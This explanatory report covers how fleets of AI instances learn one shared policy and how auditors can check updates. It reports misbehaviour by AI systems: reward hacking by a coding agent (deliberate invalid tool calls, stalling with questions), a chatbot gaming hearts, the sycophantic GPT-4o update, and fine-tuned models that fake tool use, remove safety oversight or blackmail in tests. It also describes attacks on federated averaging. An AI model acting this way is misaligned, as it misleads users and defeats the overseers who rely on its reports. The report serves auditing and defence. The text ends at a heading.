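# Auditing the safety of policies learned jointly by many deployed AI instances

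## How many deployed instances learn one shared policy

Fleet learning improves an AI system after its release. A developer collects data from many copies of the system working in different places, trains one shared policy on it, and sends the updated policy to every copy. Robot makers, driving-software companies and developers of AI agents all use some form of it. Its appeal is that a problem one copy encounters can be solved for all of them by the next day. A training mistake can reach every copy just as quickly, so people want to check each new version before it is released.

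### Terms

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system, such as a robot at a workbench, a car, or a session with a coding agent. All the deployed instances that share what they learn make up a *fleet*. According to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), the robots in a fleet run the same policy in separate environments, such as different bins along an assembly line, whereas the robots in a swarm coordinate in one environment towards a common goal.

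A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what an instance observes to what it does. It is usually written π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. The symbol θ stands for the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A policy is *shared* when the whole fleet uses it and the fleet's pooled experience changes it.

An *update* is any change to the shared policy, whether to its weights or to a store of lessons that steers it. Update k turns θₖ into θₖ₊₁. The *current policy* is the version in use across the fleet, and a *candidate policy* is an updated version that the developer has not yet released. A *snapshot* is one version frozen for testing.

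To *audit* a learned policy is to systematically examine its performance, behavior, data and decision-making, which is roughly how *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) defines the term. Auditing is also useful after release because tests before deployment catch some kinds of failure but cannot fully predict how a system will behave with real users in real surroundings, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out.

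*Verifying* a policy is narrower and stricter than auditing it. It means proving that the policy meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. An auditor might watch a robot arm make 1,000 attempts without a collision, while a verifier would prove that the commanded speed stays below a limit for every arm position in a given range. The proof covers positions nobody tried, but it establishes only the stated requirement.

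### The learning loop in a fleet of 96 robots

According to Robohub, the phrase "fleet learning" spread through Elon Musk's 2016 press releases about Tesla's Autopilot. In 2022, a method called Fleet-DAgger let robots with a common policy ask a small group of human operators for help and learn from it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, trained one policy for many tasks in rounds, using predictors that alerted a human when an attempt seemed likely to fail.

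The largest recent demonstration uses no human corrections once learning is under way. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the method, Collective Experience Learning, in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. In the version published in October 2026, they ran it on up to 96 two-armed robots from the Chinese maker AgiBot.

Humans still supply the starting point. The team took a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and trained it on human demonstrations. Operators then watched it and took over when it needed correcting, and the team trained it on those corrections too. The mean success rate over five tasks rose from 36.3% to 81.0%. After that, no one supplied further actions for the policy to copy.

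A robot sends its camera images and joint readings to cloud servers, which run the policy and return a chunk of 30 actions, about one second of movement. When the attempt ends, an operator labels it a success or a failure and resets the table. Successful attempts go into a common pool, and the policy trains by imitating the actions in them.

Failed attempts have a different use. The policy never imitates them, but they determine which successes it studies hardest. Software takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the end of a failed attempt and searches the pool for successful attempts that passed through a similar scene with the arms in a similar posture. It keeps the ten closest matches, adds a second of action on either side, and raises the priority of those stretches in training. Each chunk of actions i in the pool has a priority wᵢ, and each search changes it by the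 rule

wᵢ ← 0.88 wᵢ + (the fraction of chunk i that each matched stretch covers, summed over the matches).

Training then draws chunks in proportion to their priorities. If robots keep dropping the lid of a box, training often draws successful lid placements by other robots. Once the failures stop, the factor 0.88 gradually reduces their influence on training.

Every 500 training steps, the system sends the new weights to the servers that compute the robots' actions, and the retrained policy starts to produce new experience. The servers and robots do not wait for one another, so different robots may run different versions of the policy at the same time, and the pool mixes attempts from several versions. The system attaches the policy's version number to each set of actions it returns. An auditor needs this record to tell which version moved which arm. The software also discards any reply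 meant for a robot process that has since crashed and restarted. Without that check, training could pair an action with an observation that did not produce it, without raising an error.

The 96-robot run took one working day and produced 9,834 attempts. Some robots completed 45 attempts and others as many as 222, and a few failed most of the time while others mostly succeeded. Since only successful attempts supply actions to imitate, the more successful robots had more influence on the shared policy.

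Yu and colleagues tested each task on two robots that had not collected any of the data, with 60 trials per robot. With the largest fleet for each task, success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. Each robot spent the same amount of time collecting data regardless of fleet size, so smaller fleets also collected less data.

| Task | Before fleet learning | After, smallest fleet | After, largest fleet |
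|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

The middle column matters more to an auditor than the headline result in the right-hand column. On all five tasks, the smallest fleet ended with a worse policy than the one it started from. Three of those drops are small enough to be chance in 120 trials, but the drops in phone charging and phone packaging are not. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes may be too few and too alike to cover the failures the policy meets. The learning procedure that produced the 98.3% can also make a policy worse, so someone has to test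 the resulting policy to find out whether it improved.

These figures also measure task success, not safety. The scoring rules count some clumsy behaviour as failure, such as knocking over the vase or poking the table during stool assembly, but they do not cover people near the robot or how hard it may press on something. Operators monitored the robots' safety separately during the 96-robot run, and the published results include no measure of it. The training labels have the same gap. If a robot completed a task with a dangerous swing of its arm, the attempt would be labelled a success, and the policy would learn to imitate the swing.

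A very high score also doesn't rule out a fair number of failures. The team uses the Wilson formula for its error bars, and by that formula 118 successes in 120 trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 94% and 99.5%.

### Three ways of sharing

Collective Experience Learning is an example of central training on pooled data. The instances send in their experience, one learner trains on all of it, and one set of weights comes back. Other groups run similar loops faster. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a single policy for eight tasks on 16 robots, from stocking shelves to brewing tea. After four hours and about 60 robot-hours of new data, the policy reached an average score of 0.95. The learner broadcast the policy to the fleet every 50 training steps, and the published algorithm does not test it between training and broadcast. In a related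 system, *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), robots fetch new weights within seconds to tens of seconds and switch to them only between attempts. Human operators could step in during both experiments, which is a real safeguard with ten or sixteen robots but would be much weaker with ten thousand. Software products can use the same loop, as the code editor Cursor does with a training cycle of about five hours.

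Each instance can do some of the training itself and send only the resulting change in weights, rather than its experience. A server combines these changes, commonly by averaging them, and distributes the result. ETC Journal's *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids* (2026) describes second-hand how humanoid robots work this way. A robot adjusts its own weights after meeting a new task, and a cloud service checks them, merges them with data from other robots and sends out the improved policy. Raw recordings can stay where they are, which is good for privacy but makes auditing harder, because weight changes reveal much less about what happened than recordings do.

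A fleet can also share a memory or a library of skills without changing the weights. One agent records a lesson ("this supplier's invoices put the tax in a separate file") or saves a working procedure, and other agents look it up when they need it. An update can be a single sentence, and anyone who tests only the underlying model will miss it because the weights stay the same. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the concern that goals and values, as well as practical tips, could spread between language-model instances through shared memory banks or continued training. The post describes this as a possible pathway and does not report an observed case.

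All three differ from learning that stays in one instance. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues list the main ways a released system can keep changing: learning from its current context, using memory features, and updating its weights, which they describe as still under research. Any of these changes can be confined to one instance. If a household robot picks up a bad habit in its own kitchen, clearing its memory may be enough to fix the problem, but a habit that enters a shared policy reaches every household whose robot uses that policy.

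Local learning can make a policy perform worse on other instances, which helps explain why developers pool experience. In one comparison by Yu and colleagues, training on human corrections from a single robot cut success at stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7% on the two other robots. They think the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Pooling fixes much of this problem, but it also means that the instances no longer fail independently of one another.

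### What an auditor can examine

The most obvious thing to audit is a snapshot of the policy. Because a snapshot doesn't change, an auditor can run it many times, compare it with the current policy and, for some requirements, try to prove that it meets them. Government institutes that test AI models already work this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that evaluators test a fixed version, users receive that same version, and the result stays valid until the next update. This works well when there are a few releases a year, but if a system broadcasts new weights every 50 training steps, the certificate would be out of date before it was written. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits for language models that a provider runs on its own servers, recommends that organisations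 use a fixed version where they can get one and record which version answered each request. Both recommendations also apply to fleets.

An auditor can also examine the rule that produces updates. In general form,

θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, Dₖ),

where Dₖ is the experience that the fleet gathers under version k, and U covers everything done with it: who labels the attempts, which data the developer keeps, what the training optimises, how large the steps are, and whether the result must pass a test before release. A guarantee about U would be worth much more than a good result for one snapshot, since it would hold for policies that do not exist yet.

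Yu and colleagues prove a modest guarantee about J, the policy's probability of completing its task. If the pool contains only the current policy's own successes, imitating them uniformly moves the weights, on average, in the direction in which J rises fastest, so a small enough step raises J. If the task also consists of independent stages, and the search gives more weight to the stages where robots fail more often, a small step raises J more with the search than without it.

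The theorem depends heavily on its conditions. In the actual system, the pool also holds successes from older versions and training takes many successive steps, so the theorem does not cover a whole run. The small fleets that got worse were outside its scope and therefore did not contradict it. J is again task success, so even a perfect guarantee would not establish that the policy is safe.

The details of U mattered in experiments with 16 robots on phone packaging. The policy started with a 79.2% success rate. Sending out new weights every 500 training steps gave 86.7%, every 1,500 steps gave 80.0%, and every 100 steps gave 75.0%. When the team switched off the search and drew on all successes equally, the success rate fell to 64.2%. An auditor who approved "training on pooled successes" without specifying these settings would have approved both the improvement and the decline.

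A system's *trajectory* is the sequence of behaviours it passes through as it learns. Each policy helps create the data that later policies are trained on. If robots stop reaching for glass objects, they also stop producing experience with glass, and later policies have less and less of it to learn from. Collective Experience Learning keeps only a rolling window of recent successes, so old experience eventually drops out of the pool. Pan and colleagues leave open whether a fleet can keep acquiring skills without losing earlier ones.

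Small losses can add up as well. If a developer accepts any update that lowers the score on some safety test by at most half a percentage point from the previous version, the policy could be ten points worse after twenty updates, even though each one passed. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that current evaluation practice misses such changes by design, because it treats an AI system as finished on the day of its release. This seems right for any fleet that learns continuously, but a trajectory is also the hardest of these objects to examine in advance, since most of it has not happened yet.

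A developer with an update ready to deploy has a candidate policy, a description of how it was learned, and a record of earlier versions. The developer probably also has evidence that the candidate does its job better. But as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) puts it, "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." What can anyone establish about an update before it reaches every instance, and under what assumptions?

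## How feedback from users changes the shared policy

Operators labelled every attempt by AgiBot's robots a success or a failure. Nobody does this for a chatbot with millions of users, so its developer infers success or failure from what users do, such as pressing a thumbs-up, keeping the suggested code or sending an annoyed follow-up. Software turns each reaction into a number, the *reward*, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Every session runs the same policy, so a mistake in the reward also changes the product for people who never gave feedback.

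### From a reaction to a reward

The autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor, called Tab, has a fairly simple reward. It predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a worked example. Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. They can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

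0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 0.25. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for things like the size of the suggestion.

If someone mistyped −0.25 as −0.05, the break-even point would fall to about 6%, and programmers would start seeing suggestions that they almost always reject. The training software would report no problem, because the policy would still be maximising its reward.

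Training follows the policy gradient,

∇J(θ) = E[ R · ∇ log π(a | o) ],

where J now stands for the average reward and R is the reward for action a. Each action becomes more or less likely according to the reward it received. The average has to run over actions of the policy being trained, so data from an older version no longer quite fits. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users in order to collect data for the next one, in a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues described it. This is awkward for anyone who wants to finish testing before release, because release is a step in the training.

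Other products get much less feedback. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward. They tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for this reward, alongside a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3). Each resulting version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

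Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. Since 0.1% of messages received a heart to begin with, the larger gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The policy also changed for the 999,000 or so replies per million that received no heart. Its tone became more cheerful, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher.

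The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart in the training data. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said goodbye on every turn. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

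The heart reward also worked against safety, because users rarely gave a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one. Han and colleagues tried filtering these cases out of the training data, but that made little difference, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review.

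OpenAI already trained the model on several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse because users can favour agreeable answers. It did not say how much each change contributed.

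Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Company researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet built that work into the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

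OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it, but OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings too, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A policy trained to collect thumbs-ups would tend to do well on those ratings even if it had not become a better assistant.

The best warning came from human testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and its positive metrics, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

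By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the sycophantic version for several days, even though OpenAI was watching closely and still had the previous version ready.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results were good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Letting qualitative evidence block a release seems the most useful commitment, because it would have applied directly to this case. The first statement also promised to give more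 weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be difficult. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, are much harder to model than hearts.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a process that can release a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current policy, converts the users' responses into rewards, and computes new weights. It runs the candidate policy through its test suites, including CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the candidate and repeats the process.

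Live data is noisy. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that simulated training can compare 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, while a real user's request gets only one. Each update therefore needs a large batch of sessions. Live training also exposes customers to bad attempts, which in simulation only waste some computing time.

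A/B tests of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error bars. The measures are sensible for a coding product, but none covers security. If the agent writes a vulnerability and the user doesn't notice it, the edit stays in the codebase and counts as a success.

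Composer learned two ways around its reward. One was to make invalid tool calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. The agent works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and the training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples added nothing to the gradient. Genuine attempts at hard tasks, however, became less likely whenever they failed. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must sum to one, actions that were never penalized, including invalid calls, became more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The team does not say how it noticed the problem.

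The second exploit was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Nothing in the reward would eventually have reversed this incentive, and without intervention the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. The team caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function. Tab's reward deliberately gave zero for doing nothing, to keep poor suggestions off the screen, but a similar zero in Composer's reward let the agent avoid hard work.

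Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users complain when the agent doesn't do its job, so each exploit works like a bug report. This is persuasive for broken tool calls, which annoy people immediately, but much less so for faults that users like or can't see. The GPT-4o update, for example, had good A/B results. Complaints also arrive only after the fault has reached users. If a problem took four days to notice, a five-hour training loop could have produced 19 more versions by then, each trained on the behaviour of a faulty predecessor.

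### Narrow training can change unrelated behaviour

In these cases the policy mostly changed in ways that were rewarded fairly directly. Training can also alter behaviour that the reward does not measure, as Betley and colleagues showed in 2025. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

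Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight kinds of bad advice, including advice on health, law and car maintenance. They measured misalignment as the share of answers to 44 unrelated prompts that another model judged malicious, illegal or unethical. Training on insecure code produced a score of 17.7%, and training on subtly wrong health advice produced 61.5%. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not cause misalignment. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice first suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

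A reward alone can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers. The model received only a score for each attempt, with no examples to copy, and still became misaligned in several fields. The effect was weaker in the version with safety training, but prior safety training made no meaningful difference when the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad examples.

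Pooled feedback from a fleet will usually contain both good and bad examples. In experiments with mixed data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. These are not safe limits, since deliberate poisoning has changed models' behaviour with far smaller fractions of bad data.

Nobody sets out to reward wrong medical advice, so a more realistic test is to let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks. Wang and colleagues did this with o3-mini, which by the end of training cheated on about 80% of tasks, and they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating. On the 44 prompts, both scored 0%. Narrower tests told a different story:

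| Behaviour | o3-mini, cheating | o3-mini, baseline | GPT-4o, cheating | GPT-4o, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending to have used a tool | 27.1% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 6.6% |
| Removing safety oversight | 32.8% | 10.4% | 45.7% | 22.9% |
| Inventing facts it could not know | 65.8% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 4.3% |

An auditor who ran only the general test would have passed both models.

Later experiments found stronger effects in an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave the same model 103 coding problems with faulty tests, along with hints about how to cheat. The model became more willing to do things like blackmail someone or frame a colleague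 in test scenarios, but only in runs where it learned to cheat.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented the spread. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model this idea beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model endorsed the idea when questioned and defended it in debate, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. An auditor therefore cannot determine how a model will respond to future training just by asking for its opinions.

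To explain why the change spreads, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, and found a feature associated with quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on bad advice strengthened this feature. Artificially adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the models trained on bad advice less misaligned. Their explanation is that the model learned many personas from its original training text, and that strengthening an unpleasant one is an effective way to produce bad advice but also affects other answers. A later study, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that this training also weakens helpful features.

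*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives a compatible reason: a model can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution is more stable and efficient. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict emergent misalignment, so an auditor should not rely on intuition about which behaviours an update could affect. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

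Harmless data can also erode safety training. Qi and colleagues (2023), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following examples made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. He and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with a small number of examples selected from a larger benign dataset. Checking each example for harmful content would therefore not be enough, and a fleet that keeps training on ordinary use could come to refuse fewer harmful requests.

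Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues cut the insecure-code model's misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1% by retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code. But a developer has to notice the problem first, and they don't claim that light retraining would fix other kinds of misalignment.

### How a "Nerdy" personality spread goblins

OpenAI saw a harmless version of this problem in ChatGPT. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the pattern to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

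To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. The company applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but creature mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The company thinks the habit grew stronger because some of the model's answers containing goblins were reused in later training data.

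OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy setting. For its coding tool Codex, the company resorted to a written instruction not to mention goblins or several other creatures unless clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

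Pacchiardi and colleagues put the goblins and emergent misalignment in one category, "propensity cross-contamination", and expect systems that keep learning to be at least as exposed to it. The goblins were relatively easy to investigate because anyone can count a word, but finding the cause still took months. If a reward had instead made the model slightly less willing to contradict its users, investigators would have had no such word to search for.

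### Auditing the reward

An auditor could start by listing the reward for every possible outcome, including refusals, questions, failed tool calls and examples that the software discards. Such a list would have shown both of Composer's exploits as ways to avoid a penalty. The auditor would also need to know each reward's weight and to test changes together, since the parts of the GPT-4o update had looked good individually.

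The next step is to find out what else the reward favours. Before training starts, an auditor can repeat OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without goblins for any other feature they think to check. Han and colleagues checked in advance that their heart reward did not simply favour longer replies. They also trained versions at several reward weights, which helps reveal side effects because a change that is barely visible at a low weight may be obvious at a high one.

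The audit also needs evidence that doesn't come from the reward. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in hearts, but Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual replies from false ones. They recommend using it to approve releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. Those checks should extend well beyond the task being trained, and the model's internal features may give an earlier warning. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

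When software determines the reward, an auditor can search for exploits automatically. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a "hack agent" that looked for ways to cheat in coding environments. The developers closed the gaps it found and reran it until it found no exploits in any environment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) recommends simpler protections, such as making the checking program read-only and selecting training examples by whether they actually solve the task. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no exploit exists, but it provides much better evidence than no search. Live feedback is hard to search this way because an auditor can't return a user to the same starting point and test a thousand different replies.

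An outside auditor may be unable to try any of this. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cursor's Federico Cassano discussed the training in detail but would not describe the reward used for Composer 2. Even a thorough audit of the reward assumes that the user reactions feeding it are genuine, but someone trying to steer the shared policy can fake reactions using the same buttons as everyone else.

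## Checking what each instance contributes

Bad contributions to a shared policy include faked reactions, but they can also come from a robot with a broken motor, a hacked car, or a model whose unwanted habit gets into the text it writes. A developer's options for dealing with them depend partly on whether the instances send their experience or only the weight changes they computed from it.

### Averaging and its weakness

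McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced *federated averaging*, the standard way to combine changes in weights. In each round, a server sends the current policy θₖ to a random selection of instances. Instance i trains it on its own nᵢ examples and returns new weights θᵢ. The next policy is the weighted mean

θₖ₊₁ = Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) θᵢ,

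where n is the total number of examples. If Δᵢ = θᵢ − θₖ is the change that instance i proposes, this amounts to adding the weighted mean of the Δᵢ to the current policy. Averaging relies on all the instances starting from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting points, the result was bad, but with a common starting point the average did better than either network.

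They left corrupted contributions out of their study, and the mean has no protection against them. Suppose 100 instances have equal numbers of examples, and consider a single weight. Ninety-nine of them propose changes spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.15, so their mean is 0.10. If the last one proposes 50, the mean rises to about 0.60, and whoever controls that instance could have moved it to any value by proposing a different number. The median rises only from 0.1000 to 0.1005.

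### Clipping, trimming and the median

The simplest defence is *clipping*, which shrinks any contribution that is too large. The size of a contribution is its *norm* ‖Δᵢ‖, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a limit C, the server replaces Δᵢ by

Δᵢ · min(1, C/‖Δᵢ‖).

Any contribution whose norm exceeds a limit C is scaled down to C, which leaves its direction unchanged. *SLVR* (2025) sets C at a multiple of the median norm in each round, so the limit adjusts as the fleet's contributions grow or shrink.

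The *trimmed mean* works on each weight separately. As *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines it, the server discards the highest fraction β and the lowest fraction β of the proposed values, where β is less than one half, and averages the rest. The median is what remains when the server trims all but the middle value, or the middle two.

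| Rule | Result in the example | Share of bad contributors tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.599 | None |
| Mean after clipping at 0.2 | 0.101 | No fixed limit, but the damage grows with the share |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | 0.1005 | Up to 10% (up to β in general) |
| Median | 0.1005 | Just under half |

*ByzSFL* (2025) puts the trimmed mean's tolerance at up to 50%, which is the limit as β approaches one half.

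"Tolerated" only means that the error stays bounded. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) works out how large it can be. If a share α of the m instances is bad and each instance has n examples, the trimmed mean has an error of order

α/√n + 1/√(nm),

leaving out logarithmic factors. A larger fleet shrinks the second term but has no effect on the first. If 5% of contributors are bad, the error they cause is as large with 100,000 instances as with 100.

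That result also assumes that honest contributions are fairly well behaved in each weight. Under weaker assumptions, the error of both the median and the trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of weights, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a policy with a million weights, that is a factor of 1,000.

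### Honest instances that look bad

All these rules treat disagreement with the majority as suspicious, but in a fleet it may only mean that an instance works somewhere unusual. If five robots out of 100 work on wet floors and all propose earlier braking, taking the median discards their proposals just as it would discard those of five attackers. Yet the fleet may need their contributions most. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decentralized Sharing and Valuation of Fleet Robotic Data* that data that is common for a robot in one city or home can be rare and valuable to robots elsewhere.

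Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Beyond Easy Clients*. Eight simulated robots learned to drive to a goal without hitting anything, four in empty arenas and four among pillars. With plain averaging, the shared policy reached the goal in 68.7% of attempts across five kinds of arena. When the team gave one robot random movements during training, to imitate a broken motor, success fell to 55.0% overall and from 61.4% to 33.6% in the arena with a grid of pillars.

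One way to keep out bad contributions is to give more weight to robots that earn higher rewards. This raised the success rate with the broken robot to 67.0%, but with eight working robots the rate was 57.9%, almost 11 points lower than with plain averaging. Robots in empty arenas earn high rewards easily, so the rule gave less weight to those that had to deal with obstacles. In a simulated warehouse where none of the robots had trained, the reward-weighted policy collided in 53.0% of attempts, compared with 32.2% for plain averaging.

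Tun and colleagues propose a better measure. Each robot scores the shared policy in its own surroundings before and after training, and the server gives more weight to robots whose training improved the score, especially in difficult surroundings. This method achieved 75.5% with eight working robots and 75.6% with one broken. But the robots report their own scores, so a hacked robot could claim a large improvement.

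### Deliberate attacks

Unlike a broken robot, an attacker tries to look normal, and differences between honest instances make the attacker harder to detect. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained ten simulated driving agents to keep a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind. Without an attack, every rule they tried for combining the agents' contributions produced a policy that avoided collisions in 100% of test scenarios. They then made two of the ten agents malicious and gave the attacker full knowledge of the system. The share of collision-free scenarios fell to 14.5% with the plain mean, 11.5% with the median and 7.1% with the trimmed mean.

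The median nominally tolerates malicious agents as long as they make up less than half of the total, but here it failed with two in ten. Zhang and colleagues note that contributions vary more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary federated training, because agents work in different and changing environments. Their defence, SecApp, compares contributions with the history of past updates, picks a central one, and averages only those close to it. It kept the rate at 100% under all eight of the main attacks and with up to 40% of agents malicious, but failed when more than half were.

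Even with no attacker present, SecApp flagged 2.5% of honest agents as malicious. Its performance also depends on a setting that controls how much deviation it allows. A value of 10 worked against every attack, but at 1,000 one attack cut the collision-free rate to 18.5%, and at 0.1 the filter rejected so many honest contributions that the rate was below 24% under every attack. A developer would have to choose this value before knowing what attack to expect. The team also proves that training converges when fewer than half the agents are malicious, but this only means that the weights stabilize, and the resulting policy can still cause collisions.

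The assumption that most contributors are honest is also riskier in a fleet than it sounds. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a design for sharing attack detection between cars, excludes outlying contributions and lists the honest-majority assumption as its remaining risk. Cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so a single security flaw could cause most of them to send bad contributions at once.

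### Poisoned experience

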